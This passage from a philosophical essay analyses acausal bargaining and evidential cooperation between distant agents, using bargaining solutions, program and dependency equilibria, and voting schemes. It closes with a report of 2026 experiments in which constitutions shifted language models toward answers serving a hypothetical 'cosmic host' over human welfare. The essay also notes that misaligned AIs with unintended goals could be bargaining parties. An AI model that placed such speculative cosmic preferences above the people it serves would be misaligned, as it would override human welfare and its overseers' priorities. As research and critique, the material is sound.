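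This affects what the parties owe each other. Rawls based his objection to free-riding on a *duty of fair play*, which people owe each other when they knowingly accept the benefits of a practice they acknowledge as fair. Someone who rejects the practice should say so beforehand and avoid its benefits as far as possible. But B can't send A a protest, and if A wins and spends 8 units on B's values, B can't hand them back. Benefiting is therefore poor evidence that B regards the terms as fair. If B did its part only because 8 units are better than none, it would be in much the same position as Luke.

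One might object that this view makes the agreement redundant. If we already know that 50–50 is fair, A and B should split the units equally whether or not they bargained. That seems right for two agents with identical utility functions, but most cases are less symmetrical. It isn't obvious how many evenings a man should have if he likes his neighbour's music more than his neighbour likes his, and asking what both would accept under fair conditions may be the best way to find out. Those conditions must still be based on something other than the bargainers' interest in getting more.

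Fair terms need not be equal, either. Suppose the 0.9 reflected population, with nine beings holding A's values for every one holding B's. An impartial chooser with an equal chance of being any of these ten beings would maximise 0.9 × √*x* + 0.1 × √(100 − *x*). She would spend about 99 units on A's values, which is more than the Nash solution gives A. Someone who cared most about the worst-off being would still divide the units equally, so Harsanyi and Rawls might disagree here about what justice requires.

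A contract theorist would therefore want to know why A was so likely to win. A might have had more individuals, better weapons or a head start of a million years. The Nash solution gives A 92 units in every case, so someone who knew only the terms could not tell whether B had been outnumbered or overpowered.

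## Whether reasoning alone fixes one agreement

A's 92 units depend on the Nash solution, but A and B can never meet to adopt that rule. Each would have to conclude alone that the other will use it. If careful reasoning leads every capable agent to the same terms, their agreement looks a little like a theorem. If it doesn't, the terms could as easily have been different, which makes it harder to see how they could be the moral law.

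A reader of Critch's 2023 argument claimed that ECL implies a single optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it gives up gains from moral trade. On this view, your own values should have little influence on what you do, because they are one sample from a vast population. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics* similarly claims that such a compromise would "solve ethics for all practical purposes", but concedes that finding it would take a lot more thought and empirical study.

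Only some of the four views require reasoning alone to fix one agreement. Alexander's view depends on this most. If his superintelligences could have merged on other terms, his moral law would be whichever terms they happened to choose. Uniqueness also matters if the agreement is supposed to be evidence of what is right, since a detail that could have gone either way isn't evidence about ethics. Critch's view requires the parties to converge only on broad norms, such as one against stealing. If the agreement is only a compromise between preferences, the parties have to settle on the same terms, but it doesn't matter which terms. People who judge agreements by their fairness can use fairness to choose among the possible terms.

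An arbitrary rule can still bind people. British drivers ought to keep left because other drivers do and somebody would get hurt otherwise. Nobody thinks the left is morally better, and a rule of keeping right would work just as well. British drivers can also see which side the others are using.

### Why the terms must match

Separated agents all need to use the same set of weights, as Alice and Bob's case showed, but more than one set would work. Any of the three weights on Bob in their table would give an efficient agreement, as long as both of them used it. So the need for a shared set doesn't support the claim that there is only one optimal compromise.

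It is also unclear who "everybody" is. One critic of the claim pointed out that an agent can cooperate evidentially only with agents whose decisions correlate with its own. Those agents differ from person to person, so someone could work out a compromise that is right only for her. A defender replied that all superrational agents share their superrationality and try to infer what the others want, so their compromises should match to the extent that they infer correctly. The critic answered that he accepted superrationality too, but would still defect against the defender in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because he didn't believe their decisions were correlated.

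### What programs can enforce

In game theory, a *folk theorem* shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Moshe Tennenholtz proved one in 2004 for games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, they both get 2. A player who submitted any other program would face a defector and get at most 1.

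The same device can support much less equal terms. Suppose both players submit a program with this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, the first player cooperates 60% of the time and the second player always cooperates. Otherwise, defect." The second player gets only 1.2, but switching to another program would leave her with at most 1.

| Program that both players submit | First player gets | Second player gets |
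|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate with exact copies | 2 | 2 |
| With exact copies, first cooperates 60% of the time and second always | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| With exact copies, first always cooperates and second 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2.4 |

All four are program equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) states Tennenholtz's general result that if feasible payoffs give each player more than its minimax, some program equilibrium achieves them. A player's minimax is the lowest payoff to which the other players could hold it.

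Programs that look for exact copies are fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes them defect. Programs that simulate each other can be more robust, though *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that an earlier simulation-based approach covers much less than Tennenholtz's full range of outcomes. But simulation still leaves more than one possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium whatever other programs the players could have written.

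Even the simplest rule of reciprocity allows two outcomes. If two parties each follow the rule "share with the other if and only if it would share with me", they can consistently both share or both refuse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that no finite chain of "it will share if I will share if it will share" selects one of these outcomes. Agents can use Payor's lemma to reach cooperation without the chain, but only if they already have a suitable policy.

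Glass also ran a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English. In each round one player, the dictator, read the recipient's strategy and either split a sum equally or kept all of it. A language model decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best, which somewhat supports the idea that reciprocity is widely attractive.

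The strategies still disagreed about how to treat indiscriminate sharers, who share with everybody. One took from them, on the grounds that they subsidise exploiters. Another treated each recipient as that recipient would treat an indiscriminate sharer, so it took from the first strategy. Glass found that either norm can keep conditional cooperators cooperating, and that the mix of strategies in the population determines which norm does better. Indiscriminate sharers die out under the first norm and survive under the second. Most people would see a large moral difference between these two societies, but reciprocity alone doesn't determine which one will emerge. Because the players couldn't revise their strategies, the tournament is much better evidence of which norms can be stable than of which ones free reasoners would choose.

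### Beliefs that support themselves

In ECL nobody reads anybody's code, so Treutlein needed another account of stability. The usual one is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which each party's act is the best one for it given what the others do. (This is separate from the bargaining solution, which John Nash also devised.) When parties are causally separate and each one's utility is a sum over what happens in each place, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which everyone serves their own values and ignores everyone else's. Causal reasoning therefore does lead separated agents to a nearly unique outcome, but one without cooperation.

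Evidential reasoners can do better, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an equilibrium that suits them, the *dependency equilibrium*. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he introduced it in 2003 to make sense of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this equilibrium, the parties share beliefs about how their acts are correlated, and no party, reasoning evidentially, would expect more from an act other than the one it will perform.

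Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma believe there is a 99% chance that both will cooperate and a 1% chance that both will defect. A player who learns that she has cooperated expects a payoff of 2, and one who learns that she has defected expects 1, so cooperating is better. If they were certain that both would cooperate, they couldn't work out what defecting would indicate, because they can't calculate probabilities conditional on an event that has no chance of happening. Spohn's definition deals with this by letting the 1% shrink towards zero.

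Spohn proved a folk theorem for two players, and Treutlein extended it to many players who are unsure of one another's values. Under this theorem, any definite plan that is at least as good for everyone as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose each party believes that the others will carry out such a plan if she does, and will go back to serving their own values if she doesn't. Carrying it out then gives her the plan's payoff, and departing from it gives her at most what she would have had without a deal, so each party does best to carry it out.

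The proof does not require the plan to be fair or even efficient. All three deals in the table for Alice and Bob are dependency equilibria, including those in which one of them takes the whole gain. So is a wasteful deal in which Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's values and Bob spends 3. That deal gives Alice 11 and Bob about 3.86, whereas spending 2 each would give Alice the same 11 and Bob 4. Treutlein concludes that the concept of dependency equilibrium alone does little to narrow down what the parties should expect of one another.

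Mathematicians who study dependency equilibria have reached a similar result. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) notes that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the set of solutions to the equations for dependency equilibria as high-dimensional. The solutions form continuous families, so a party can often shift the terms slightly in its own favour and still be in equilibrium.

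Exact copies mostly avoid this problem, since they can only cooperate together or defect together. Alice and Bob have different utility functions and resources, so the rule "do what the other does" doesn't determine what either should do.

One could reply that the parties cannot choose what to believe about correlation. If distant agents would respond to a fair offer and ignore a greedy one, Alice should believe this, and many of the possible equilibria would rest on false beliefs. This is a good reply, but it makes the terms of the agreement depend on how agents happen to think. Treutlein adds that an agent cannot simply find out the correlations and then choose, because it might change them by committing itself early.

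### Four ways to divide 100 units

The parties could narrow the range by adopting a bargaining solution, but they would have to adopt the same one. Suppose two parties must divide 100 units of a resource. The first party's utility is the number of units it gets, *x*. The second has diminishing returns, and its utility is √(100 − *x*). Without a deal, both get zero.

| Rule | First party's units | First party's utility | Second party's utility |
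|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: maximise the product of the gains | 66.7 | 66.7 | 5.77 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: give each the same fraction of its largest possible gain | 61.8 | 61.8 | 6.18 |
| Rescale both utilities to run from 0 to 1, then maximise the sum | 75 | 75 | 5 |
| Maximise the sum of the utilities as they stand | 99.75 | 99.75 | 0.5 |

The last rule is easy to dismiss because its result depends on the units of utility. If we multiply the second party's utility function by 10, the first party gets 75 units, and if we multiply it by 20, the second party gets all 100. The rule would make sense only if the numbers measured something comparable between the parties, such as welfare, and we can't tell from the utility functions alone that they do.

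The other three rules do not depend on the units, and each has some appeal. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives the same result as Gauthier's when there are two parties, each party gets about 62% of the most it could have hoped for. Rescaling gives each party's whole range of outcomes equal importance, but it can leave a party worse off than with no deal when the starting point isn't zero. All the divisions in the table are efficient, so wanting to avoid waste doesn't help the parties choose between them. If two people had to divide the 100 units without conferring, they might well ignore all four rules and take 50 each.

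### The axioms behind the Nash solution

The main argument for the Nash solution is that a few plausible requirements leave no alternative to it.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Individual rationality | Nobody does worse than with no deal |
| Pareto optimality | No feasible agreement would be better for one party and at least as good for the rest |
| Scale invariance | Changing the units of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement |
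| Anonymity | Swapping the parties' labels swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the agreement |

The example shows how the axioms together lead to the Nash solution. We can express each party's utility as a multiple of what it gets under that solution, so that 66.7 for the first party and 5.77 for the second both count as 1. On this scale, no division of the units gives the parties more than 2 in total. We can then imagine a larger set of options that includes every way of sharing a total of 2 or less. The parties' positions in this set are identical, so by anonymity and Pareto optimality they should get 1 each. Many of these options aren't available, but 1 each is, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the parties should still choose it when the unavailable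 options are removed. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original utility scales, on which the first party gets 66.7.

The fifth axiom is the most disputed. Suppose the first party can never use more than 66.7 units. The Nash solution still gives it 66.7, as it did without the cap, even though this is now the most the first party could get and the second party is making all the concessions. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the cap lowers the first party's share to about 48 units. The rule's defenders replace the fifth axiom with the requirement that, all else equal, a party whose best possible outcome improves should not end up with less.

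Treutlein prefers a different substitute for the fifth axiom, which also leads to the Nash solution. It requires that if some parties take their agreed payoffs and leave, and the rest renegotiate over what remains, they should arrive at the terms they already had. He also thinks that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule handles parties with shared goals badly. In his example, two parties with identical utility functions and a third with a different one have a surplus of 1 to share. The rule gives the third party 1/2, whereas the Nash solution gives it 1/3, because two of the three parties want the other result. The example supports the Nash solution if the two are separate parties. If they count as one, the third party's share under the Nash solution rises to 1/2. Distant bargainers would therefore also have to agree on which of them count as separate parties.

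The first four axioms can also be disputed. Scale invariance rules out comparing how much each party would benefit, which Harsanyi's impartial chooser has to do. Treutlein regrets that anonymity does not account for how much each party contributes. Agents could reject either axiom without making a logical error.

### Settling on what stands out

Agents might still converge on the Nash solution because each expects the others to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an option a *focal point*, and Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be one for ECL. Several sets of axioms lead to it, as do some models of ordinary haggling. In the best-known model, the parties take turns making offers, with a small chance each time that the talks will collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein hopes that acausal bargaining would resemble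 such haggling, but theorists have modelled haggling only between parties that interact.

There is also a market argument for dividing the resource in the example 66.7 to 33.3. If 1 unit of the second party's utility trades for about 11.5 units of the first party's, this division produces the largest total value and gives both parties gains of equal value. No other division does both at any exchange rate.

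Simplicity may matter more than any of these arguments. The Nash solution maximises a product, which is an easy idea, and Treutlein expects many civilisations to discover it early, as economists on Earth did. On Google Scholar he found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky one, though he admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and earlier publication. These economists are also only one sample, and they read one another's work, so their preference is weak evidence about what aliens would find obvious.

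Experiments with language models give another reason for caution. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to match an unseen partner's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the models with groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham who had answered the same questions. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, especially where the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

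Longer reasoning did not help the models and sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family matched one another better than mixed groups did. Stronger models might do better, and bargaining theory has more structure than a list of arbitrary options. Still, the results fit the idea that finding a focal point depends more on shared background than on depth of thought, and distant civilisations might share very little background.

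Even parties that agree on the payoffs may not know who should do what. In one of Treutlein's examples, two parties can reach the Nash payoffs of 1 each in two ways: both contribute 0.5 to each party, or each contributes 2 to itself and −1 to the other. If the first party contributes 2 and −1 while the second contributes 0.5 to each, the payoffs are 2.5 and −0.5, and the second party would have been better off with no deal. Treutlein thinks such cases would be rare, because they require both parties to face exactly the same constant trade-off, and he suggests that the symmetrical plan of contributing 0.5 to each would stand out.

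If every capable agent chose the Nash solution because it was focal, we could predict their terms, but we would not have learned that the terms were right. Similarly, if two friends both go to the Eiffel Tower because it is the obvious place to meet, that gives them no reason to think it is the best place in Paris.

### Two parties who do better without the third

With three or more parties, some of them may prefer a separate agreement among themselves. Treutlein gives an example with three parties that have three options each. The brackets in the table show the utility each option produces for parties 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

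| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Party 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Party 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Without a deal, everyone chooses option 1 and gets 3. If parties 1 and 2 both switch to option 2, they get 5 each and party 3 still gets 3. But under the Nash solution party 3 must gain something too, since otherwise the product of the gains is zero. Parties 1 and 2 can help it by sometimes choosing option 3. If each does so with probability *q*, and otherwise chooses option 2, they get 5 − *q* each and party 3 gets 3 + 4*q*. The product of the gains is

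(2 − *q*) × (2 − *q*) × 4*q*,

which is largest when *q* is two thirds. The payoffs are then about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67.

Party 3 gains twice as much as either of the others, although it does exactly what it would have done without a deal. Parties 1 and 2 can each get 5 by leaving party 3 out, whatever it does in response, so the Nash solution is unstable here. Treutlein notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would also give party 3 the largest gain, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

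The payoffs (5, 5, 3) are stable, because no group of parties could guarantee all its members more. But reasoning toward stable terms would not always lead the parties to a single agreement either. If party 1 chose option 1 with probability 0.4 and option 2 otherwise, while party 2 kept to option 2, the payoffs would be (5.2, 4, 3), which are also stable. Party 2 would prefer its earlier payoff of 5, but only party 1 can restore it, and party 1 would lose by doing so.

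There is also a moral objection to breaking away, and its strength depends on who party 3 is. If it is a rich civilisation that offers nothing in return, the others may owe it nothing. If it can offer nothing because it is poor, the Nash solution gives it help it would not get under the stable agreements. Parties 1 and 2 could learn that party 3 is poor and still prefer 5 to 4.33. Party 3 at least keeps what it started with in this example, but in another of Treutlein's cases, two parties who cooperate leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

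## How values and resources shape the agreement

Even if every capable agent used the Nash solution, different groups would reach different terms, because the solution depends on what the parties want and own. Anyone who treats the terms as morally authoritative is therefore deferring partly to the distribution of resources and partly to whichever values happen to be common among agents able to bargain.

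### One joint goal, many possible weights

Suppose a party wants to replace its own goal with a joint one that respects everyone's wishes. At a minimum, if every party likes one plan at least as much as another, the joint goal should not rank the other plan higher. Harsanyi proved that the only joint goals that meet this requirement are weighted sums of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights, and Treutlein applies this theorem to acausal cooperation.

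Efficient agreements lead to the same result. On a graph with Alice's utility along the bottom and Bob's up the side, the feasible set is a region, and the efficient agreements lie along its upper right edge. If this edge bulges outwards, we can draw a straight line at each point on it that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line is the rate at which the parties can exchange one utility for the other, and the weights express the same rate. For example, when Alice and Bob each spend 2 units on Bob's values, giving Bob one more small unit of utility would lower Alice's utility by 2 such units, so the weight on Bob is 2.

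This also explains why separated parties need the same weights. In the earlier case, Alice used a weight of 1.58 and Bob used 2.24. Bob gave up 2.24 units of Alice's utility to gain the last unit of his own, when Alice could have provided that unit by giving up 1.58 units of hers.

The theorem works only if the edge bulges outwards. Suppose two parties have only three options, which give them (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is efficient, but it never has the highest weighted sum. When the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, while one of the others scores at least 5. The problem disappears if the parties can toss a coin between the first two options, because that gives each an expected 5, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient.

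Every efficient agreement gives all the parties one goal, but the theorem puts almost no limit on what that goal is. If Alice and Bob used all 15 of their units on Alice's values, they would be maximising a weighted sum of their values with a weight of zero on Bob's. A slave society can be efficient in the same sense. Only the weights are morally interesting, and the theorem doesn't determine them.

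### One vote per person or one per joule

Bostrom lists several voting schemes that a cosmic order might use. It could give one vote to each person, country or civilisation, or to each joule of free energy or simple computing operation. It could also give extra votes to civilisations that arose earlier, have more power or hold certain kinds of preferences. The table applies four of these schemes to three imaginary civilisations. One is crowded and poor, one is middling, and one has few people but a lot of energy and very efficient computers.

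| One vote for each | Crowded | Middling | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Civilisation | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Joule of free energy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Computing operation | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Bostrom doesn't choose between the schemes. He thinks it would be wrong for us to pick the one that seems fairest and insist on it regardless of the cosmic order's norms. That advice makes sense for a newcomer to an existing order, but it doesn't help the members who have to establish one.

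The parties also need to put their utilities on a common scale before votes can serve as weights. Oesterheld suggested dividing each utility function by a measure of how much it varies across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord supported this method in 2020. They showed that it makes each voter equally likely to change the result, under fairly strong assumptions about what the voters don't know.

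However, this method can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal, as can rescaling every utility to run from 0 to 1. In one of Treutlein's examples, the method requires one party to give up 1 unit of its own utility to raise the other's by 3, although the other has nothing worth offering in return.

The same problem affects any scheme that fixes the votes without regard to what each party could get alone. The rich civilisation in the table owns 60% of the energy and would be unlikely to join an agreement that gave its values 1% of the weight. One person, one vote may be a good principle of justice, but self-interested bargainers would adopt it only if the populous civilisations also had a lot to offer.

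Treutlein prefers to use a bargaining solution to choose a point on the Pareto frontier and then work out the weights. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's version of the Nash solution still takes some account of how many agents there are of each kind. It raises each kind of agent's gain to a power equal to that kind's share of the population, then multiplies the results.

Suppose three quarters of all agents have one set of values and a quarter have another. Each has 1 unit of resources, and *x* units spent on either set of values in one place produce √*x* of utility. Without a deal, the average utility per place is 0.75 for the common values and 0.25 for the rare ones. Under the weighted solution, every agent spends about 85% of its resources on the common values and 15% on the rare ones, which raises the averages to about 0.92 and 0.39. If the two sets of values counted equally in the product,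 the split would be about 77% to 23%.

An advantage of weighting by population is that relabelling the parties doesn't change the result. If we described the common kind as three separate kinds with the same values, their gain would enter the unweighted product three times, and the agreement would move from 77% to 85% although nothing real had changed. With population weights, the agreement is 85% either way. Treutlein also thinks these weights seem reasonable to someone who doesn't yet know which kind of agent she will be.

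### When Alice and Bob swap resources

Alice originally had 10 units and Bob had 5, and only Bob's values had diminishing returns. The table shows how the Nash solution changes if they keep their values but swap resources.

| | No deal: Alice, Bob | Nash solution: Alice, Bob | Units spent on Bob's values | Weight on Bob, if Alice's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has 10, Bob has 5 | 10, 3.16 | 11.31, 3.84 | 3.7 | 1.92 |
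| Alice has 5, Bob has 10 | 5, 4.47 | 7.62, 5.43 | 7.4 | 2.72 |

The total is 15 units in both cases, and both parties want what they wanted before. But twice as many units now go to Bob's values, and Alice has lost about a third of her utility. If the agreement were evidence of what is right, we would have to say that Bob's values deserve twice as much support when he happens to own more.

Any bargaining rule that lets both parties gain, not only the Nash solution, will choose different terms before and after the swap. With the original resources, Alice accepts only deals that give her at least 10. After the swap, Bob must get at least 4.47, which takes at least 5 units, so Alice can get no more than 10. The only agreement acceptable in both cases is therefore the one that gives Alice exactly 10, and it gives the whole gain to Bob under the original resources and to Alice after the swap.

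Influence is not proportional to wealth here, unlike in the schemes that count joules. If Alice had 1,000 units instead of 10, she and Bob would still spend a combined 3.7 units on Bob's values. Her gain from a deal is what Bob spends on her values minus what she spends on his, and each unit is worth the same to her however many she already has. Her wealth therefore doesn't affect the deal, as long as she has the 1.85 or so units she needs for her part. The change in the table comes entirely from Bob having 10 units instead of 5, which gives him more to offer and a better outcome without a deal.

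Alice and Bob could also give their utilities equal weight. Each would then spend half a unit on Bob's values, giving Alice 14 and Bob 2. Bob would refuse, because he can get 3.16 alone. If the numbers measured welfare, an outsider might still think this outcome was best, because it has the largest total. But she might first want to know how Bob came to have only 5 units, which Gauthier and Rawls thought could affect whether the terms were fair.

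### Values that are easy to satisfy

Suppose three parties agree on weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and spend shared resources to maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. The same weights can produce very different worlds, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

| Utility from *x* units | Share for the 70% party | Share for the 20% party | Share for the 10% party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of *x* | 70% | 20% | 10% |
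| Square root of *x* | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| *x* itself | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The parties maximise the weighted sum by giving each unit of resources to the party whose utility gain, multiplied by its weight, is largest. With logarithmic utility, a party that already has *x* units gains about 1/*x* from one more. The three parties' weighted gains are therefore equal when their shares match their weights. With square roots, the shares are in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 49 to 4 to 1. With linear utility, every unit adds the same utility, so the party with the largest weight gets everything, even if the weights are 34%, 33% and 33%.

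The two losers in the linear case would refuse, because they could do better by keeping what they own. If a unit of resources is equally useful to each party wherever it is, they can only agree on equal weights. But with equal weights, every division of the resources gives the same weighted sum, so the joint goal doesn't favor any division. Each party may as well spend its own resources on itself, as it would without an agreement.

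The gains from trade also depend on whether returns diminish separately in each place or only across the whole multiverse. Bob gains from trading with Alice because his first few units in her part of the world are worth so much to him. But suppose he wants a large library and doesn't care where the books are. His utility then depends only on the total spent on his values, so moving a unit from one place to another doesn't help him. Every unit he gains is a unit Alice loses, and they have nothing to trade. Treutlein leaves out of most of his analysis both values with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse and the view that average wellbeing is what matters, because they make the mathematics much harder.

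The hope that acausal trade would produce a world with room for everyone's ideals therefore depends on what the parties want. It would be reasonable if most of them wanted a mix of many things in every place. But a paperclip maximiser, or a total utilitarian who values each additional happy life as much as the last, may be more like Alice than Bob.

### Partners who may not exist

Unlike distant agents, Alice and Bob each know that the other exists. Treutlein studies two kinds of agent that are equally common overall. Each agent has some reason to think that its own kind is more common among the agents it can't observe, for instance because whatever produced its values may also have operated elsewhere. Let *q* be the probability that any given distant agent is of the other kind, and let *p* be 1 − *q*. The population is large enough that each agent can ignore what it does for itself and consider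 only what others do.

If utility is the square root of resources, the Nash solution raises each agent's expected utility, as a proportion of what it would get without a deal, by

√(*p*² + *q*²) / *p* − 1.

The table gives this gain for three values of *q*, and for logarithmic utility when each agent has 100 or a billion units to spend.

| Probability that a distant agent is of the other kind | Gain with square roots | Gain with logarithms, 100 units | Gain with logarithms, a billion units |
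|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square roots, the gain almost disappears once each side thinks the other is fairly rare. Stuart Armstrong called this a *double decrease*. When *q* falls, a unit of help given to the other kind is less likely to come back, so each agent gives less. The help also counts for less, because fewer agents send it. When *q* is 25%, each agent spends a tenth of its resources on the other's values, and when *q* is 10%, it spends about 1.2%.

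With logarithmic utilities, each agent spends a share of its resources equal to *q*, so when *q* is 10% it still gives away a tenth of what it has. This is because the first few units do a great deal of good, while an agent with a billion units loses little by giving up a hundred million. Treutlein connects this case with what Eric Drexler called *Paretotopia*, a future so rich that the parties have far more to gain by cooperating at all than by enlarging their own shares. On these assumptions, two kinds of agent with a billion units each would keep trading until each thought the other's frequency was below one in a billion.

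An agent's influence therefore depends partly on whether others expect it to exist. A gentle civilisation that nobody would have thought of gets nothing from the agreement, however many of its kind there are and whatever they would have given in return. In Treutlein's model, a party loses influence in the same way whether others think it is rare, think it has little to offer, or doubt that it reasons in a way that would lead it to cooperate. This may be unavoidable in a bargain, but under most moral theories a person's claims on others wouldn't depend on how likely those others thought she was to exist.

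Treutlein warns that these results assume the agents start with the same beliefs about which values are common and update them on what they learn about themselves. If their starting beliefs differed, the gains could be smaller or the analysis could fail altogether. The approximation may also fail if there are about as many kinds of agent as there are agents. Each agent would then expect only a few others of its kind, and what it did for itself would no longer be negligible.

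### Who the parties might be

Estimating the terms of the agreement would require knowing how common different values are among agents able to bargain, but humans know of only one inhabited planet. An AI with enough computing power might do better by modelling which kinds of planet form, how life could evolve on them, and what the resulting civilisations would want or build. It would have to look for groups of agents with similar goals, because any precisely specified goal would be very improbable. A goal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising anywhere could still matter if a million agents would have it once it arose, since the expected number of such agents is a thousand. But it isn't obvious that even a very clever reasoner could estimate such numbers from so little evidence.

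There is some reason to expect evolved species to have overlapping values. Those that build civilisations have to raise their young, share work and settle disputes, which is part of Critch's argument for familiar norms. But evolution can also produce tastes with no wider use, such as a peahen's preference for long tails. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might converge later, once they have AI advisers and can reliably redesign themselves. He doesn't think the continuing disagreement among human societies counts heavily against this, because such large changes in technology lie ahead. That is a fair answer to someone who rules convergence out, but it gives much less support to the idea that convergence is likely, or that it would be towards something good.

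Many of the parties might instead be AIs with goals their makers never intended, as Dai feared. Their effect on the agreement depends on whether their goals are alike. Suppose nine tenths of the agents are such AIs, divided equally among 900 unrelated goals, and the remaining tenth share the same humane values. If each goal's weight matches its share of the agents and utilities are logarithmic, the humane values get 10% of the resources. If utilities are square roots, they get about 92%, because each of the 900 goals has so little weight. Every party would still accept the square-root agreement, because it gives each of them about 9.6 times as much utility as it would get alone.

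If all the AIs had gone wrong in the same way, the result would be close to the reverse. The humane values would still get 10% of the resources with logarithms, but only about 1.2% with square roots. The content of the agreement therefore depends heavily on whether failures mostly point in one direction, as Bostrom suggests they might. He offers this only as a possibility, since nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to say.

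Some civilisations also have more to offer than others. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that cultural evolution favours expansion into space, because a single splinter group can launch a colonising mission even if the rest of its society would rather not expand. Suppose 1% of civilisations expand, and each ends up with a thousand times the resources of one that doesn't. The expanders would then control about 91% of all resources, which would give them about 91% of the votes if votes were allocated per joule, but only 1% if each civilisation had one vote.

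This selection for expansion may not be so strong. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argue that limited resources and the difficulty of coordinating across light years would prevent a civilisation from expanding exponentially for long. Advanced civilisations might also prefer to hide or leave others alone. Even if expanders control most resources, we can't infer how they would use them. A civilisation might colonise a galaxy to fill it with copies of itself, to protect any life it found there, or to stop somebody worse from arriving first. Selection for expansion disfavours values that require leaving the stars untouched, but it is compatible with most others, including some very bad ones.

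### Tests on language models

In March 2026, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* reported an attempt to ask current language models about cosmic norms, since no superintelligence is available to ask. The work, which the post describes as exploratory, examined whether written instructions could make models more willing to choose what a cosmic host would prefer.

The instructions were a constitution, a document setting out an AI's values. The experimenter began with a 37-clause draft modelled on principles published by the AI company Anthropic. Language models playing six delegates then proposed amendments to each clause. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a representative of cosmic coordination. A further step combined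 the amendments into finished documents. One set the probability that a cosmic host exists at 90%, and another set it at 10%.

The models then chose between answers to 30 dilemmas that other language models had written using themes from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. For each dilemma, one answer gave priority to human welfare, one to reducing suffering, and one to the preferences of the cosmic host. Most models went through the dilemmas three times in each condition. The experimenter also tried a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing policies that similar reasoners could all adopt. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often three of the models chose the cosmic answer, compared with having no constitution.

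| Model | 90% constitution | Decision-theory constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for the two Claude Opus models and 0–11% for the two GPT models. Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and GPT models reducing suffering. The 90% constitution raised Claude Opus 4.6's cosmic choices by only 3 points and lowered GPT-5.1's. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from human welfare by 18 points, but mostly towards reducing suffering. The 10% constitution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic choices by 15 points.

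The experimenter gave the models questions about Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, to see whether the models were following the decision theory or merely reacting to talk of aliens. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. OLMo's instruct model moved the other way, which suggests that its cosmic answers didn't come from following the argument. Claude Opus 4.5's results show that a model can give more evidential answers without becoming much more willing to serve a cosmic host.

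These results rest on too few answers to support much. Each of the 30 dilemmas was answered three times, so a change of 3 percentage points is about three answers out of 90. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and most of the constitutions, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to science fiction written by other models. The decision-theory constitution also omitted the 90% version's rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, which may be why Gemini chose the cosmic answer more often. As a useful control, the post suggests a constitution of similar length and structure with incoherent contents. Training a model on a constitution might also affect it differently from putting the constitution in its instructions.

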